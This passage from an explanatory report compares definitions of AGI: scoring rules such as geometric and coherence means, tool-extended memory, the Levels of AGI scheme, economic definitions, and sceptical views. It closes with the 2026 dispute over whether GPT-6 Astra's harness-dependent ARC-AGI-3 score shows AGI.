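Both averages are cases of the generalised mean that Zhou and colleagues used to combine abilities, with an exponent p of 1 for the ordinary average and 0 for the geometric mean. An exponent of −1 gives the harmonic mean, in which weak scores have even more influence. The next table shows what happens to M's result if its memory score rises slightly:

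| Rule | M, memory 0% | M, memory 1% | M, memory 10% | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 81 | 81 | 82 | 81 |
| p = 0.5 | 73 | 75 | 78 | 81 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 57 | 72 | 81 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 9 | 50 | 81 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 | 10 | 81 |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, from October 2025, averages the results over all exponents from 1 to −1 instead of choosing one, so a system needs fairly even scores to do well. N still gets 81, while M gets about 32.

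On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. (Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5 a total of 57.) GPT-5 scores 50 with an exponent of 0.5, 16 with an exponent of 0, and close to 0 with −0.5 or −1. The argument for penalising gaps is that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power.

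A penalty for gaps fits the ordinary meaning of "general" better than a plain average does. The exact numbers are harder to defend, because they depend heavily on scores near zero. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0, but it comes out at 16 because the calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 scored 1% for memory storage instead, its average would rise by only 0.1 points, but by my calculation from its current profile, its coherence score would rise from about 22 to about 36.

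A score of zero also does not necessarily mean that an ability is absent. A system that recalled 80% of the words in the 48-hour memory test would fail, just like one that recalled none. The choice of pass mark has little effect on the ordinary average, but it can sharply lower the geometric mean.

Another problem is how finely to divide the abilities. Applying a weighted geometric mean inside each domain lowers GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19%, because it failed the card-sorting test. Its score for auditory processing drops from about 60% to nearly 0%, partly because it scored zero on rhythm and musical judgement. Under this method, a person who understood speech perfectly but couldn't judge rhythm or music would also score close to zero for auditory processing.

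Low scores can also come from hard tests rather than missing abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies the same method to 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 scored 94% on one of them, a mathematics competition, and 1% on another, a set of much harder competition problems. Most people would say that GPT-5.1 can do mathematics and that the second set is very difficult. Its average over the 17 benchmarks is 58, but its harmonic mean is about 11, and would be about 28 without the harder set.

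The paper's main outside check compares GPT-5's two overall scores, 24 and a plain average of 58, with its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% in two versions. The 24 is closer, but this is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and a combined score for ten domains have different scales, and an easier benchmark would have matched the plain average instead.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a still stricter rule. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, takes the worst result within each family, and requires a minimum in every family, so M would fail at memory. Its AGI level also requires sustained improvement without human help. Because only the worst result in each family counts, adding a test can never raise a system's result and may lower it, so a single faulty test could keep a very capable system from qualifying.

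### Filling the gap with tools

Someone could reply that M does not need a memory of its own if it can keep notes. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, adapt a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers in which a man with Alzheimer's disease looks for a museum in Manhattan. With directions in a notebook, he goes straight there. Without the notebook, he eventually finds it by wandering the regular grid of streets. In a wood, with neither a notebook nor a phone, he cannot find his way at all. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to the man, his notebook and his surroundings together.

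If M is allowed to use a searchable archive, its memory score could rise from 0% to, say, 60%. Its average would then be 87% and its geometric mean 86%, so the choice between the two rules would matter far less than whether the archive counts as part of M.

Burnell and colleagues would count built-in tools, partly because the human brain also consists of connected modules. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues object that very long context windows need a lot of computation and do not scale to tasks with weeks of accumulated material. But they say that long-term memory could be a separate module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. They therefore seem to object only to add-ons that do some, but not all, of what memory does.

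This makes the disagreement partly testable. A notebook is better for storing facts, such as an address, than skills, such as a tennis serve. A tester could teach M a new skill over several days, with its archive available, and measure how much it improved. If it improved about as much as people do, there would be little reason to keep its score at zero.

Other abilities may also make up for a gap without any tool, as when strong reasoning lets a system work out a formula it cannot recall. But M could not use reasoning to work out what a client said last week.

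### Most tasks and most paid work

Two influential definitions do not combine ability scores. One is the scheme usually called "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Position* (2023). It describes a system by its depth, or how well it performs a task compared with people, and its breadth, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

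*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists performance levels for AGI. A "Competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. An "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Emerging" AGI ranks below these, and the scheme placed ChatGPT at that level in 2023. A system can also reach a high level in one narrow field, as AlphaGo did in Go.

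Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind* explains. A system only has to show that it can do the tasks, without being deployed first. Physical skills add to its generality but are not essential. Morris and colleagues set requirements for a future benchmark rather than providing a finished set of tasks and weights. If every task counts equally and a Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on more than half of them, M could well qualify. For example, if 30 of 100 tasks require memory from one day to the next, M could fail all 30 and still pass the other 70.

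This standard is much easier for M to meet than the later framework from the same company. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, write that a system that lags behind people in any of the framework's ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. But the comparison with skilled adults is demanding in another way, because probably nobody is as good as the median professional at all three of translation, programming and accounting, let alone at most tasks.

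"Most tasks" also creates a sharp boundary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the scheme for treating systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality instead. With more levels, a system that passes 49 tasks out of 100 would not fall into a completely different category from one that passes 51, but someone would still have to choose the 100 tasks.

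OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It leaves open whether "most" refers to the number of tasks or to their value, and whether physical work counts. Both choices affect the verdict on M, as this invented economy shows:

| Kind of work | Share of tasks | Share of pay | Can M do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and mathematics | 15% | 30% | Yes |
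| Other desk work that fits into one session | 20% | 25% | Yes |
| Desk work that relies on memory of clients and projects | 30% | 25% | No |
| Physical work | 35% | 20% | No |

M can do 35% of the tasks if they all count equally and 55% if they are weighted by pay, so it is an AGI only under the pay weighting. Leaving out physical work raises the equally weighted share to 54%, and M then qualifies under both weightings.

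Weights based on pay also change as AI spreads. If M made programming and mathematics so cheap that total pay for them fell by three-quarters, the work it could do would make up only 42% of all pay, and M would no longer count as an AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* mentions a definition used in forecasting that avoids this by fixing the list of jobs. Under that definition, AI must be able to automate more than 90% of economic roles as they stood in 2025, whether or not firms have adopted it.

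The best argument for an economic definition is that it measures one of the main reasons people care about AGI. Its weakness is that economic value is not a mental ability. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that would make human labour obsolete. They also cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. By that standard, M could qualify by selling software to enough customers, without learning anything new.

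A forecast date for "AGI" means little without the exact definition, because small differences in wording can change the date a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts are now old, and part of the 69-year gap may come from how people respond to different questions.

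### Whether a set of tests can measure generality

All these definitions assume that a set of tasks can represent tasks in general, which Barack and Jaegle deny. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks and argue that performance depends on context. A mathematics exam with a calculator requires different skills from the same exam without one, so changing the context also changes the task. In their view, a collection of tests with a scoring rule is therefore another particular task, that of getting a high score on the collection.

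In Barack and Jaegle's example, which resembles systems A and B at the start of the report, one agent scores 1.0 on one test and 0 on another, and a second agent scores 0.5 on both. Someone who believes in a single scale of intelligence and weights the tests equally has to call the agents equal. Barack and Jaegle conclude that AGI in the strict sense is impossible and that the idea makes no sense unless we qualify what "general" means.

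They consider the objection that a machine could outperform the smartest person at everything people now do. They answer that building such a machine would require new technology and infrastructure, which would also change what people could do, so the machine would have to be compared with people in that new world. This answer seems weak, because a tester could give the person and the machine the same tools on the same day and see which did better.

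Barack and Jaegle's point about test collections is stronger, but it applies to every test. A driving test also consists of particular manoeuvres on particular roads, yet it is useful because people who pass usually drive better elsewhere than people who fail. Barack and Jaegle accept that performance on a test can be empirically connected to performance on other tasks, and deny only that the connection is necessary. An empirical connection is enough for a qualified kind of generality. A researcher can state a range of tasks and contexts, test a system on a varied sample, and check the resulting predictions on tasks outside the sample, much as Zhou and colleagues did with unseen benchmarks.

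The sceptical argument therefore rules out generality without a stated range, but it does not show that talk of general AI is meaningless. M may be general over work that fits into one session but not over work that lasts a month, and its users need to know which range is meant when someone calls it an AGI.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) sets out a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether it is testable, requires breadth, is clear about autonomy, specifies whom to compare the system with, and stays the same over time. The framework deliberately has no total score. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it and who can change the rules.

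The framework's test case is the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The middle column gives its verdicts, which rely on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The last column adds what each kind of definition would need for a verdict on GPT-6 Astra:

| Kind of definition | Verdict on the claim | What a verdict on Astra would need |
|---|---|---|
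| Performance on tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough | Agreement on which tasks are enough |
| Economic | Undecided | Results from a wide range of jobs |
| Levels of AGI | No, only "Emerging" | Comparisons with skilled adults on most tasks |
| Human profile | No, because of gaps such as memory | Tests in all ten domains |
| Efficient learning | No, because of low ARC-AGI-2 scores | A rule about harnesses and earlier training |
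| No shared definition possible | None | Nothing would settle it |

Much of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult". A system can beat such a person on many separate tasks and still lack abilities the person has. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but require a system to match the adult's whole profile of abilities. The framework makes this difference easy to see, but its ratings are less certain, because one author chose the definitions and rated them all, and nobody has checked whether other raters would agree.

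The argument over Astra in September 2026 followed the same pattern. OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The ARC Prize Foundation scored Astra at 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the harness, and said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. By 7 September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had also disputed that Astra was AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*.

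One can accept both scores and still agree with Marcus. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes his 2022 definition, which requires flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. Success in short games is some evidence of flexibility and resourcefulness but shows little about reliability in ordinary work. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which places ARC-style puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, a domain that contributes at most 10 of the 100 points.

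Someone who defines general intelligence as the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently could reasonably call Astra an AGI based on the same 99.9%. More tests could settle part of this disagreement, such as whether OpenAI's features help equally with other long tasks, but not whether the definition should include lasting memory or reliability at work.

The framework's audit is useful because OpenAI built the model, designed the features behind the higher score and stands to gain if people believe that AGI has arrived. Under terms OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until OpenAI declared AGI and an independent panel confirmed it. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. A commercial interest is a good reason for someone other than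 OpenAI to set the definition before the results are known, although it does not make a score wrong.
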